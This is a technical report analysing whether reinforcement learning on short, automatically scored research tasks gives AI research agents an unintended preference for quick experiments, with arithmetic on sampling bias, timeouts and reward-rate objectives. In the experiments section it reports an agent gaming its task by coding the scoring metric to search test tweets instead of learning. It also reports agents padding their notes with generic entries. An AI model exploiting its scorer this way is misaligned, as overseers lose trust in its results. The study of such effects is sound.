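# Do AI research agents learn to prefer quick experiments? Short-horizon preferences from training on verifiable research tasks

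## How AI research agents are trained, and what a short-horizon preference would be

An AI research agent is a language model that runs experiments with little or no human help. It edits files, executes code and reads the output to improve something measurable, most often another machine learning model. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. Each attempt must be scored, and the easiest way to do this is to choose tasks that a program can score within minutes or hours.

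This report examines the hypothesis that an agent rewarded in training only for fast, checkable experiments may come to favour them in general, even when it has ample compute and a slower experiment would teach it more. The effect would matter most for long-horizon research, whose value shows only after long, expensive or large-scale work. There is little direct evidence. Most of the relevant studies measured something close to this preference without isolating it, so the definitions need care.

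### From the research loop to the reward

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is close to the smallest complete example of a research agent at work. The agent receives one file containing a small language model and its training code. It edits the file, trains the small model for five minutes, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the small model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The loop trains only the small model, not the agent, which is an off-the-shelf model such as Claude.

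RL adds a second loop around the first. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a score, and the algorithm updates the model's weights based on the scores.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to improve the code for training nanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The model reads the code and proposes one improvement in ordinary English, which might be to average the network's weights over the course of training. A separate automated system turns the proposal into code and trains nanoGPT for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward is 1 divided by the validation loss (nanoGPT's prediction error on unseen text), or 0 if the code fails.

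The unmodified code reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best recipe from a separate evolutionary search by Si and colleagues reached a loss of 3.141, which gives 0.318. On these figures, going from broken to working code raises the reward about 27 times as much as going from the unmodified code to the best recipe.

The algorithm updates the model using each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average score in its group, rather than its raw reward. Si and colleagues ran groups of 128 proposals, and the average reward at the start of training was 0.194, so a proposal that only matched the standard recipe would have had an advantage of about +0.11, and a broken one −0.19. (GRPO, the algorithm they used, also divides by the spread of scores in the group, which rescales the advantages without changing their signs.) The update then makes the text of above-average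 attempts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. In the basic version, every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, including the words in which the model chose what kind of experiment to try, so training could form a habit of choosing certain kinds of experiment.

An algorithm of this kind pushes up the mean reward, the average score of all attempts. A researcher often cares more about the best-of-*k* reward, the highest score among *k* attempts, because one good idea makes up for many failures. The two can differ widely. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on old data-science competitions, and OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of them with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight.

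Si and colleagues fixed every run at 25 minutes to prevent large differences in run time, so run time plays no part in their reward. In other designs, it can affect training. If experiments differ in length, waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers can avoid the wait with asynchronous training, which updates the model as attempts finish. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) points out that slow actions then yield fewer samples than quick ones over the same period, and proposes weighting each update by the action's duration to compensate. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead penalise each action for the time it takes, so that the agent learns to maximise reward per unit of time. If an agent trained this way favoured quick experiments, it would be doing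 what its designers wanted, at least while time was still scarce. The hypothesis concerns a preference that designers did not intend, or one that persists after the conditions that justified it have changed.

### What the tasks look like

A verifiable task is one whose result a program can score without human judgment. Most public task sets for research agents consist of short tasks of this kind.

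| Task set | Use | How attempts are scored | Time limit | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT environment (Si and colleagues) | RL training | 1 / validation loss; 0 if the code fails | 25 minutes per experiment | 8 GPUs |
| Replica (Falck and colleagues) | RL training (242 tasks) and testing (68) | AI judge with a rubric | 60 minutes per attempt | One-seventh of an H200 GPU |
| ML-AutoResearch (Cai and colleagues) | Training by imitation (555 tasks) | Evaluation script for each task | Under 30 minutes requested; one published example allows 5 hours | One RTX A6000 GPU |
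| MLE-bench (Chan and colleagues) | Testing | Grading code, compared with human leaderboards | 24 hours per attempt | One A10 GPU |
| autoresearch (Karpathy) | Running agents; others use it for testing | Validation bits per byte | 5 minutes per experiment | One GPU |

The 25-minute and five-minute limits each apply to a single training run, and the agent cannot request a longer one. The 60 minutes in Replica and the 24 hours in MLE-bench cover the whole attempt, including debugging, so an agent could in principle spend nearly all of that time on one experiment, which would still be limited to a day on one GPU.

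MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent submits a file of predictions, and local grading code scores it. Chan and colleagues estimated that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten for 15, not counting the time to train models. *EurekAgent* (2026), a paper on agents for scientific discovery, still gives the benchmark's official setting as 24 hours and a single GPU.

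Chan and colleagues did not train any models on MLE-bench, but benchmarks can also be used for training. Si and colleagues report that other groups have applied search and RL to benchmarks with clear performance metrics, a category in which they include MLE-bench, MLGym and RE-Bench (another set of machine learning engineering tasks).

In the Replica tasks, introduced in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), an agent must reproduce one figure from a published paper without seeing the original. Unlike the other tasks, these are scored by an AI judge, which spends up to ten minutes grading each attempt on five dimensions, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the agent used its compute budget well. Replica's tasks are therefore not verifiable in the strict sense, but they are as short as the others. Falck and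 colleagues kept them short to get enough finished attempts per hour for RL, and because they believe that experimenting quickly with minimal versions of an idea is a valuable skill in its own right. When the original experiment won't fit into an hour, the prompt instructs Faraday, the agent they trained, to run the most faithful scaled-down version, and the rubric rewards doing so.

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, instructed GPT-5 to write tasks that would each run in under 30 minutes on one GPU. The published example, a question-answering task, has a five-hour limit and an expected training time of three to five hours, so the 30-minute limit was not strictly enforced. Cai and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5's recorded attempts, and they describe RL on the same tasks as a natural next step. They excluded recordings longer than 32,768 tokens (word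 fragments), which removed about 35% of the raw attempts. This filter measures text length, not computing time, but it kept the longest recordings out of the smaller models' training data.

Short tasks are attractive because they make training much faster. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday for at least 461 updates, each on a batch of 80 attempts. If each update waited one hour for its batch, 461 updates would take about 19 days, but with week-long experiments they would take almost nine years.

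All three training efforts in the table started from openly available Qwen models, and their limits and scoring rules are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable details for their research agents. Falck and colleagues describe existing agents as heavily trained on well-specified, closed-ended problems, which is plausible, but they are writing as outsiders. Using the table to infer the habits of frontier agents therefore requires assuming that the large companies' private tasks resemble the public ones. There is some reason to think they do, because waiting for long experiments slows training for anyone who uses RL.

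### Research taste, and the hypothesis stated exactly

Researchers use the phrase research taste for judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. It is hard to train because the feedback is so poor. The blogger shash42, in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, notes that outside rewards for research, such as whether it had any impact, arrive late and are noisy, and that a large experiment can run for months, which leaves little room for trial and error. Nor do experts agree much, even in hindsight. When Falck and colleagues had people with research training rank finished replications, the rankings of two humans correlated at only 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical order. (The tasks were ones on which two AI judges disagreed, so presumably harder than usual.)

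A short-horizon research preference would be a particular distortion of taste: a learned tendency to choose quick, checkable experiments even when a slower one has higher expected value and compute is not scarce. Some notation helps to pin it down. Call the time from proposing an experiment to having a scored result its feedback delay. Let *V* be the expected value of an experiment, *D* the extra feedback delay of the slow one, and *c* the real cost of each extra hour, in compute and in waiting. An agent with sound judgment picks the slow experiment whenever

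*V*(slow) − *V*(quick) > *c* × *D*.

An agent with a short-horizon preference picks it only when

*V*(slow) − *V*(quick) > (*c* + *λ*) × *D*,

where *λ* is a surcharge on delay that matches no real cost. The hypothesis is that *λ* is above zero in trained research agents, that RL on verifiable tasks put it there or raised it, and that it carries over to tasks unlike the training ones. If *c* is zero, an agent with sound judgment takes whichever experiment is worth more, and whatever reluctance remains is *λ*. This is bookkeeping and makes no claim about what goes on inside the network.

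Counting quick experiments cannot establish *λ*, because even a researcher with excellent taste will run many of them. A ten-minute pilot that could rule out an idea is often the best experiment to run first.

The word "checkable" in the definition adds another complication. Being quick to run, easy to implement and easy to score are separate properties of an experiment, but they often occur together and so are easy to confuse. Changing the learning rate of a very large training run takes one line of code and produces a single number, but the run may last weeks. Testing a new attention mechanism on a tiny model also produces a number, and the run takes only minutes, but the programming is difficult and takes days. Testing whether a model's explanations of its own answers are any good takes an afternoon to set up and run, but no program can score the result.

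Feedback delay partly combines these, since writing the code, running it and scoring the output all take time, so experiments on agents need to separate them. In the nanoGPT environment every run lasts 25 minutes whatever the idea, so running time cannot explain why Si and colleagues saw their model drift towards simple ideas. Ease of implementation could explain it, since a broken script loses reward. Their result is evidence that RL can narrow an agent's choice of experiments, but not that it makes agents avoid slow ones, because the model had no slow ones to avoid.

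### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose an agent with a large budget keeps running ten-minute experiments. A learned preference would explain it, but so would several more ordinary things.

An agent may run small experiments because compute really is scarce. Small experiments make sense for an agent with an hour and a seventh of a GPU, or one whose user pays by the GPU-hour. If scarcity is the whole explanation, the agent's experiments should grow with its budget. In an early test of this kind in the MLE-bench study, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o no GPU, one GPU or two. It won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of competitions respectively, differences within the margin of error. In the logs they read by hand, the agent never tried to use the second GPU, and agents in general rarely mentioned how long their code would run. They seem not to have considered the budget at all. These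 2024 systems are a poor guide to current ones, but they show that small experiments need not result from weighing the compute budget.

The agent may also be unable to manage long work, which requires it to keep track of a job over hours, notice when something has gone wrong and remember what the experiment was for. Chan and colleagues saw agents fill their context windows by opening files thousands of lines long, and saw runs end early after commands overloaded the machine's memory or disk. In Faraday's training set-up, an attempt ends when the text exceeds the 128,000-token window. An agent that would probably fail at a week-long experiment is right to value it less, so its quick choices may be sensible. In the notation above, *V*(slow) is low and *λ* may be zero.

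How long an agent keeps working can also depend on its instructions and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, passes it their output and controls when the session ends. Two of the three harnesses in the MLE-bench study often stopped well short of the limit, sometimes within minutes, although the prompt told the agent to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. The third, AIDE, kept prompting the model for improvements until the time ran out or it had made 500 attempts at a solution. All three ran the same model, GPT-4o, so a difference between agents in different harnesses may come from the harnesses. Prompts can also limit the work explicitly, as when Replica's prompt asks for a scaled-down experiment.

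Habits copied from people are the hardest of these to rule out. Before any RL begins, language models learn from human writing, including research papers by people who had deadlines and limited compute. A model that imitates them may propose experiments small enough for a graduate student's budget. As shash42 remarks, a paper leaves out all the iteration that led to it, so a model trained on papers learns little about the waiting involved. Models can also copy habits from other models. The student models trained by Cai and colleagues learned from GPT-5's attempts and could have picked up its habits along with its skills. Preferences learned in these ways could do the same damage as preferences learned from RL on verifiable tasks, but changing the RL would not necessarily remove them.

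### A test that could tell them apart

The observation that would count for a learned preference is an agent that still makes the quick choice when compute is free and it knows the slower experiment to be worth more. To make that convincing, an experimenter would have to close off the alternatives:

- Compute costs nothing and there is no deadline. Free compute alone is not enough, because waiting has a cost of its own.
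- The agent has shown, when told to run the slow experiment, that it can see it through.
- The prompt does not mention speed or scale, and the harness neither cuts long jobs short nor nags the agent for its next step.
- The same model takes the test before and after RL, which separates what the RL added from what the model had already absorbed from papers or from a teacher.
- The quick and slow options are equally easy to implement and equally easy to score.

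It is difficult to test whether the agent knows that the slow experiment is worth more. An experimenter can tell it so, with numbers, but then the question is close to arithmetic. A capable model may answer it correctly and still behave quite differently during real work, where it has to estimate the values itself. A preference could lie in those estimates, with the agent sincerely rating slow experiments too low. To detect this, the experimenter has to know from earlier runs what each option yields, and the agent has to have enough information to work it out and actually commit its time to one option. Such a test is expensive because someone has to run the slow experiments first.

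## Theory: how training could favour quick experiments

Training can favour quick experiments even when the reward ignores time, because an experiment's length affects which tasks are practical to train on, which attempts finish before the time limit and how soon results reach the model. Some training objectives also explicitly penalise time. Simple arithmetic shows how strong each effect could be. Most of the sources are engineering reports that describe a problem and a workaround, and few measure the preferences agents learned as a result.

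### Tasks too slow to train on

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train a model on that task. One of his conditions for easy checking is that each solution can be verified within a few seconds. Hardly any machine learning experiments finish that quickly, so developers have to pick short tasks or shorten long ones.

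In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that each run of an agent's code took nearly 200 seconds on average on standard machine learning engineering tasks. RL training runs code at every step of an attempt and makes several attempts at each task. With 20 steps and eight attempts (round numbers for illustration), one task would use almost nine hours of machine time. Zhou and colleagues traced most of the delay to the size of the datasets, so they had language models write new tasks with only 50 to 200 data points each. Code then ran in under 15 seconds, which would cut the nine hours to under 40 minutes.

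With so little data, a long training run does little better than a short one, so an agent trained on these tasks will rarely get a better result by waiting for a longer run. Training on them did improve performance on real tasks. On the easier MLE-bench competitions, the agents' medal rate was 20% to 67% higher, in relative terms, than that of versions trained only by imitation. The medal rate measures skill, so it doesn't show which experiments the agents would choose if they had more time.

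RL changes the probability of choices the model made, so leaving slow experiments out of training does not directly push the model away from them. A preference for quick experiments would result only if a habit formed on small tasks (change something, read the score, change something else) carried over to settings where a slow experiment is available, and theory cannot settle whether it would.

### Slow attempts that never finish

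Now suppose the training tasks do include a slow option. One idea takes a minute to test and scores 0.64, and another takes 20 minutes and scores 0.70. If every run finishes, the slow idea is better. If 20% of the slow runs hit the time limit and score zero, the slow idea's average falls to 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56, and an algorithm that maximises average reward should favour the fast idea. The two ideas break even when about 8.6% of the slow runs time out.

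Harsher penalties lower the timeout risk at which the fast idea becomes the better choice. Tian and Yang give failed scripts a reward of −10 rather than zero. If a timeout received a reward of −10, a risk of 0.6% would be enough.

Crashes work the same way, since a longer run gives the machine more time to break down. If a machine had a 1% chance of crashing in any given minute, it would spoil 1% of one-minute runs and 18% of 20-minute runs. Developers can correct for this. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Upstage Solar team, 2026) describes RL for a 250-billion-parameter model built for long agentic tasks. The training system logs why each unsuccessful attempt failed and discards attempts in which the environment collapsed. If more than half of a group's attempts remain, it duplicates some of them to restore the group's size. Otherwise, it drops the group. A crash then no longer counts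 against the idea the agent was testing. An experiment that ran past its time limit is harder to handle, because the agent could have chosen a shorter one.

An agent that learned to avoid slow runs under these conditions would have correctly learned that *V*(slow) was lower in its training environment. This would become a problem if the time limit were removed and the agent kept its low estimate.

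### The sampling bias in asynchronous training

Asynchronous training adds another effect, which *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* derives as follows. Suppose the model chooses an action with probability *p*, and the action takes time *d* to run. In a training period of length *T*, the machines return about *pT*/*d* results for that action. Each result pushes the action's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage *A*, so the total push is about

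(*pT*/*d*) × *A*.

An action that takes half as long has twice the influence at the same advantage. Weighting each update by duration cancels the *d* and leaves *pT* × *A*, which depends only on how likely the action was and how well it did. (In practice, the correction uses each action's duration relative to the batch average, which keeps the updates from becoming too large.)

To show the size of the bias, we can add a third idea to the two above, one that fails after a minute and scores zero. The model starts with equal probabilities for all three, and each idea gets 20 of the 60 minutes of machine time.

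| Idea | Duration | Reward | Results in 20 minutes | Advantage | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 minute | 0.64 | 20 | +0.31 | +6.2 |
| Slow | 20 minutes | 0.70 | 1 | +0.37 | +0.37 |
| Failing | 1 minute | 0 | 20 | −0.33 | −6.6 |

The average reward over the 41 results is 0.33. The slow idea has the higher advantage, but the fast idea gets about 17 times the slow idea's total push. If the results are weighted by duration and the baseline is still 0.33, the slow idea gets about 1.2 times the push of the fast one.

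Much of the bias in this example comes from the failing idea, whose results lower the average so far that the fast idea scores well above it. Without the failing idea, the remaining 21 results average 0.643, just above the fast idea's score. The fast idea's advantage is then slightly negative, and training moves probability towards the slow idea, but at about a tenth of the rate it would if both ideas took a minute. In this case, the bias slows the shift towards the better idea but does not reverse it.

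Even with the failing idea included, the slow idea should win eventually, because failures become rarer as the model learns to avoid them. Once there are more than about 11 slow results for every failure, the average rises above 0.64 and the model starts to choose the fast idea less often. By then the model may hardly ever try the slow idea, and a real training run may well end before the slow idea wins.

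The formula depends on treating *p* as the idea's share of machine time. Suppose instead that 300 machines each draw one of the three ideas at random, run it to the end and then draw again. Before the first slow result arrives at minute 20, they return about 600 quick results, half of them failures. By then nearly every machine is running the slow idea. Slow results then start to come in, and over a long enough period all three ideas return results equally often, so the slow idea is under-counted only at first. Once the counts had evened out, weighting by duration would overcorrect, giving the slow idea about 26 times the push of the fast one.

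A head start can still do lasting harm, because in real training the model keeps changing while the slow runs finish. The first 600 results would already have moved it towards the fast idea, so it would start fewer slow runs and get fewer slow results later. Discarding late results would make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports a fall in run times on one task, which is consistent with any of these versions and also with timeouts.

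### How training systems correct for it

Engineers' accounts mostly describe the head start that short attempts get by finishing first. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company MiniMax, agents' attempts take anywhere from seconds to hours. If the trainer always takes whichever attempt finishes first, short and easy tasks dominate the early batches and hard ones pile up in later batches, which makes training unstable. *LoongSage* (2026), which describes a software framework for training agents, warns of a bias towards shorter attempts when there is no limit on how many times the model can be updated during a long one.

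A strict queue would remove the bias, but one very slow attempt could then hold up everything behind it. MiniMax's compromise lets the trainer take finished attempts in any order from a window at the front of the queue, for example the first 30%. The window moves forward only as the trainer uses the attempts at its front, so quick attempts far back in the queue have to wait. *LoongSage* offers a version of the same rule with a window of one batch. If complete groups are still waiting when an update happens, it returns them to their data source instead of dropping them.

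The Solar team says a batch full of short attempts could lead the model to associate length with reward. Its system therefore generates several times as many attempts as one batch needs before the first update, which gives the long ones time to finish. At each update, it sorts the waiting attempts by length, divides them into bins and draws one from each bin, so that every batch covers the full range of lengths. Within a bin, it takes the stalest attempt first, before that attempt becomes too old to use.

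The Solar system also salvages long attempts that began under an older version of the model. It records which version wrote each token and counts a token as fresh if the model has had no more than a set number of updates since. If enough of an attempt is fresh, the system trains only on the fresh part.

Neither measure was designed for research agents, and both could miss the problem in their case. The sorting appears to use text length, so an experiment that runs for a day and prints three lines would count as short. An agent also usually decides what to test near the beginning of an attempt, so the text containing that decision is the first to go stale. When a slow experiment turns out well, training could then reinforce the agent's write-up of the result without reinforcing the decision to run the experiment.

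It is unclear how many developers this affects. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most large-scale RL for language models is still synchronous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says that the company now uses asynchronous training for nearly all of its RL tasks. Zhou and colleagues avoided asynchronous training by making every experiment fast. That removes the sampling bias, but only because there are no slow experiments left.

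### Credit that arrives late

A research attempt can involve dozens of rounds of writing and running code, with one score at the end. Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes it much harder to work out which actions deserve credit. MiniMax's agents can take thousands of actions in an attempt, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* says that rewarding only the final outcome is insufficient.

Noise in a late reward increases the number of runs needed to find out which kind of experiment is better, though it doesn't favour either kind. Suppose the scores of both the fast and the slow idea vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. It takes about 22 runs of each before the 0.06 gap between them equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes 200, which increases the machine time for the slow idea from seven hours to 67. If training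 doesn't include enough machine time for this, the model will keep whatever preference it had before, which might well be a preference for small experiments copied from human papers.

The usual remedy for this noise is to add intermediate rewards, which may favour quick experiments more than the noise itself does. Zhou and colleagues give partial rewards for reaching performance milestones. MiniMax rewards well-structured reasoning steps and penalises badly formed commands. Such rewards make learning more efficient, but they can only go to things that a program or another model can check early, so an experiment whose value only becomes clear at the end earns nothing extra.

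MiniMax's formula for adding up later rewards also includes a discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every action between it and the choice being evaluated. With a factor of 0.999 (an illustrative value), a reward 1,000 actions away would count for 37% of its full value. The discount depends on the number of actions rather than the hours they take, so it doesn't directly penalise waiting for a slow experiment. An agent that starts a week-long run with one command and then reads the result has taken two actions, whereas an hour of debugging could easily take 50.

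### Average scores and safe ideas

RL of the usual kind raises the mean reward, which disadvantages ideas that usually fail and occasionally do very well. Compare a safe idea that always scores 0.64 with a risky one that scores 1.0 in 5% of attempts and 0.3 in the rest. The risky idea's mean is

0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335,

so training on the mean reward will move the model towards the safe idea. A researcher who can make 50 attempts and keep the best should do the opposite. The chance that at least one of 50 risky attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the expected best score is about 0.95. Fifty attempts at the safe idea still give 0.64. The risky idea has the better expected maximum from 13 attempts upwards.

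This is only an indirect reason to expect a preference for quick experiments, because risky experiments are not always slow. Training the same model for twice as long is slow but fairly safe, while testing an odd new architecture on a tiny model is quick and will probably fail. Training on mean reward discourages slow experiments to the extent that they are also unlikely to succeed. When an idea is both slow and risky, the effects compound. An idea with a 5% chance of success needs 20 attempts on average to work once, which takes 20 minutes of machine time if each attempt takes a minute and 20 weeks if each takes a week.

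### Objectives that charge for time

Some developers deliberately include time in the reward. MiniMax adds a bonus that shrinks as an attempt takes longer relative to a reference time, to encourage agents to run tools in parallel when this would give the same result as running them one at a time. A research agent could also earn the bonus by choosing a shorter experiment. In the running example, the slow idea leads by 0.06, so the fast idea would move ahead if its speed bonus were larger by more than 0.06.

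Tian and Yang build the whole objective around the reward rate (total reward divided by total time), adapting an older theory of decisions whose consequences take varying amounts of time. The algorithm estimates a going rate *ρ* and charges each action accordingly:

relative reward = *r* − *ρd*,

where *r* is the action's reward and *d* its duration. In simplified form, the method starts with *ρ* at zero and finds the best action, which in the running example is the slow idea at 0.70. That idea earns 0.035 per minute, so *ρ* rises to 0.035. At that price the slow idea's relative reward is 0 and the fast idea's is 0.605. The fast idea earns 0.64 per minute, which becomes the new *ρ*, and the choice no longer changes. At the final rate, the slow idea has a relative reward of 0.70 − 0.64 × 20 = −12.1. Any charge above about 0.003 per minute is enough to put the fast idea ahead.

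The formula can favour a script that crashes on its first line over a genuine attempt. The crashed script earns nothing but uses almost no time, so its relative reward is close to zero, while a genuine attempt that earns less than the usual reward per unit of time ends up below zero. To prevent this, Tian and Yang count every failed script as having used the full time limit, in addition to giving it the −10 penalty.

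A reward rate makes sense when quick gains add up. The slow idea scores −12.1 because the agent could have run the fast idea 20 times in the same period and collected 12.8 points. If each run further improved the same program, those points might represent real progress. Tian and Yang's set-up is partly like this, since the agent starts each round from one of its better earlier scripts. One of their tasks is to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and a series of small savings could be the right way to do that.

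Repeating one finding twenty times adds no value, though, and many research questions have no quick version. Only a long run can show whether a training method still helps at a hundred times the scale, or whether a model becomes unstable late in training. An agent that maximises its reward rate will give up valuable answers to questions like these for many quick, less valuable ones.

While machine time is scarce, the penalty *ρ* counts as part of *c* in the earlier notation. If the agent still applies it when compute is free and nothing else is waiting to run, it counts as *λ*.

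### Pressures that favour longer attempts

Some training setups do not favour quick experiments, and a few favour slower ones. In synchronous training, the model is updated only after every attempt in a batch has ended. If all the attempts finish and the reward ignores time, duration does not affect the update, and slow ideas produce results as often as the model proposes them. Time limits still matter, and *LoongSage* applies timeouts to stalled requests even in its synchronous mode.

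The way an algorithm averages over long and short attempts can also make attempts longer. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate websites from screenshots. The standard loss divides an attempt's contribution by its number of steps, so each step of a long attempt counts for less. At the start of training, failed attempts were more common than successful ones and averaged 12.5 steps, compared with 5.1 for successes. The penalty on each step of a failure was therefore about 2.4 times weaker than it would have been at the length of a success.

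Under this loss, the attempts grew longer, and the text the agent wrote at each step grew by about a third. When Bai and colleagues divided by a constant instead, the attempts became shorter with almost no change in the success rate. Doubling the step limits under the standard loss made the agent's notes grow even longer, as their explanation predicts. They ran each configuration only once, but the test set had 1,167 tasks.

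In the longer attempts, the agents padded their notes with generic entries and ran into the step limit, which is not patience in any useful sense. As with discounting, the number of steps has little to do with feedback delay, because a very long experiment may need only a few commands. So this pressure could make a research agent wordier without making it more willing to wait for a result.

### Would better rewards be enough?

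If these mechanisms were the whole problem, developers should be able to solve it by rewarding slow experiments at their true value and correcting the sampling. Models would then learn good judgment about which experiments to run. This fits Wei's view that what a model can learn depends on what a developer can verify.

A rival argument is that the main obstacle to scientific judgment is how little of the work models control during training, rather than imperfect rewards. People develop this judgment from feedback that is noisy, incomplete and late, so imperfect rewards can't be what prevents models from doing the same. A model can form its own sense of how well an attempt is going, and the outside reward only needs to keep that sense roughly on track. Control matters more, on this argument, because training strengthens whatever produced the model's own choices. Students learn which questions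 are worth asking by picking a question, designing the experiment and seeing how it turns out. If they are given a finished plan, they learn to carry out plans instead. Language models spend most of their training like this, first learning to predict text that other people wrote and then using RL to learn from problems that somebody else chose. The remedy would be to let models direct whole projects, starting as early in training as possible.

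Part of this follows from how RL works. Zhou and colleagues, for example, update their model only on the text it wrote and leave out the tools' output. If the developer chose the task and fixed the length of every run, the model made no decision about either that the update could reinforce or discourage. The arithmetic on noise also supports the argument, since noisy rewards make learning slower and more expensive but don't bias it.

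The rest of the support is mostly analogy. In one experiment, a kitten that walked around a chamber developed normal visual coordination, while a second kitten that was carried through the same surroundings did not. This is good evidence that control can matter for learning, but weak evidence about which experiments a language model will learn to prefer.

What the reward measures also matters more than the argument implies. In the three-idea example, the model chooses freely, and training still reinforces the fast idea 17 times as strongly as the slow one. A model that picked its own projects and received a score within minutes would learn to pick projects that score well within minutes. It might learn this faster than current agents do, because training would also adjust its choice of project. Human feedback is noisy, but some of it arrives years later and reflects whether the work held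 up.

The two accounts make different predictions about current agents. If lack of control is the obstacle, an agent that never chose the length of its experiments in training should have undeveloped judgment about length, and *λ* should stay roughly where pretraining left it. If the reward is the obstacle, *λ* should rise most in agents that could choose and received quick scores. An experimenter could test this by assigning experiments to some agents in training and letting others choose their own, then giving half of each group quick scores and the other half delayed scores that reflect longer-term value. The agents with free choice and quick scores would best distinguish the two accounts, because the control account predicts that they will judge length better, while the reward account predicts that they will prefer speed more strongly.

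## Training experiments: what agents choose after learning from scored research tasks

Three published experiments each cover part of that design. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, by Sherry Yang, Joy He-Yueya and Percy Liang, came out in September 2025 and later appeared at ICLR. Si and colleagues' RL runs and Tian and Yang's work on reward rates followed in 2026. All three experiments scored the model soon after each attempt, so they have no group with delayed scores for comparison, and none was designed to measure a preference for quick experiments. They do show how small models' behavior shifts when a program scores their work.

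| Study | Model | Training tasks (a separate model for each) | What the model writes | Length of a run | Time in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, He-Yueya and Liang | Qwen2.5-3B | 12 Kaggle competitions | A short plan and a script | The model's choice, up to a timeout | None |
| Si and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | nanoGPT; improving the training of a maths model | An idea in ordinary English | Fixed | None |
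| Tian and Yang | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 Kaggle competitions; nanoGPT | A script, or for nanoGPT a description of a change | The model's choice, up to 10, 20 or 25 minutes | A charge for each second |

### When the model chooses how long to run

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang took their 12 competitions from those in MLE-bench where the untrained model could produce a valid submission within 128 tries. Training lasted one to three days per competition on eight GPUs. A script received its competition score if it produced a valid submission, and otherwise received −10 plus 0.1 for each stage it completed, such as loading the data or training a model.

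The clearest drift towards speed came in a competition to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. Under ordinary asynchronous training, the average run time of the model's scripts fell steeply, and the model settled on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a script that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. Slower methods did better. After training with the authors' corrections, the model wrote one script that tried different settings for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. That script took 115 seconds and scored 0.66.

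This looks like what the hypothesis predicts, but the slow method had little advantage here. GPT-4o scored 0.638 on the same competition after 100 hours in the AIDE harness, no better than the one-second regression.

The penalty for failure also made the quick script a sensible choice. The slow script earns 0.02 more reward when both work, but a failure lowers the reward by more than 10. If the slow script is just 0.2 percentage points more likely to fail, the quick one has the higher average reward. The extra failures could be timeouts, but they could just as easily be bugs, since more can go wrong in a script with a random forest and a search over settings. Logistic regression is both quick to run and easy to write, so the falling run times cannot show whether the model was learning to favour scripts that run quickly or scripts that are easy to write.

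A second competition suggests that ease matters by itself. The task was to pick out the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. The model ended up coding the competition's measure of word overlap and using it to search the test tweets for a phrase, without any machine learning. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang attribute this to sparse feedback. A small model often fails to load the training data, and without partial credit that failure gets the same score as a nearly correct program. A method that doesn't use the training data avoids this failure.

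### What duration weighting changed

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang weighted each update by the script's run time to counter the drift towards fast scripts. Without this weighting, the model quickly settled on the linear method instead of finding slower, better ones such as gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another. In an essay-scoring competition, a gradient-boosting script from the model trained with the weighting ran for 281 seconds and scored 0.73.

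Even so, the average run time tended to fall during training. The paper does not establish why, but the method leaves at least two pressures toward shorter runs. One is the −10 penalty, which the weighting can amplify. In a single batch, a script that fails after ten minutes gets about 600 times the downward push of one that crashes after a second. This evens out if slow scripts are rare in proportion to their length, as they are in the method's derivation, but otherwise slow failures count for too much.

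The other pressure comes from how the training loop fills a batch. It generates some multiple of the 128 scripts it needs and updates the model as soon as 128 have finished. If the multiple is two and 60% of the scripts take one second, about 154 of the 256 scripts are quick, and they fill the batch before any slow script finishes. Duration weighting doesn't affect scripts that never enter the batch. The paper doesn't give the multiple or explain what happens to the late scripts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

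The evidence that the weighting improved scores is also weaker than the evidence that it changed run times. The comparison with and without weighting shows run-time curves and the methods the model ended up using, but includes no table of scores across the 12 competitions. In a different comparison, on the pizza task, the trained model's best script scored 0.643 when every prompt asked for a solution from scratch and 0.663 when half the prompts asked it to improve an earlier script. Duration weighting was presumably used in both cases. If so, weighting alone left the score about the same as the one-second regression's, and the gain came from revising earlier work. With three runs and standard errors of 0.004 and 0.011, none of these differences is large.

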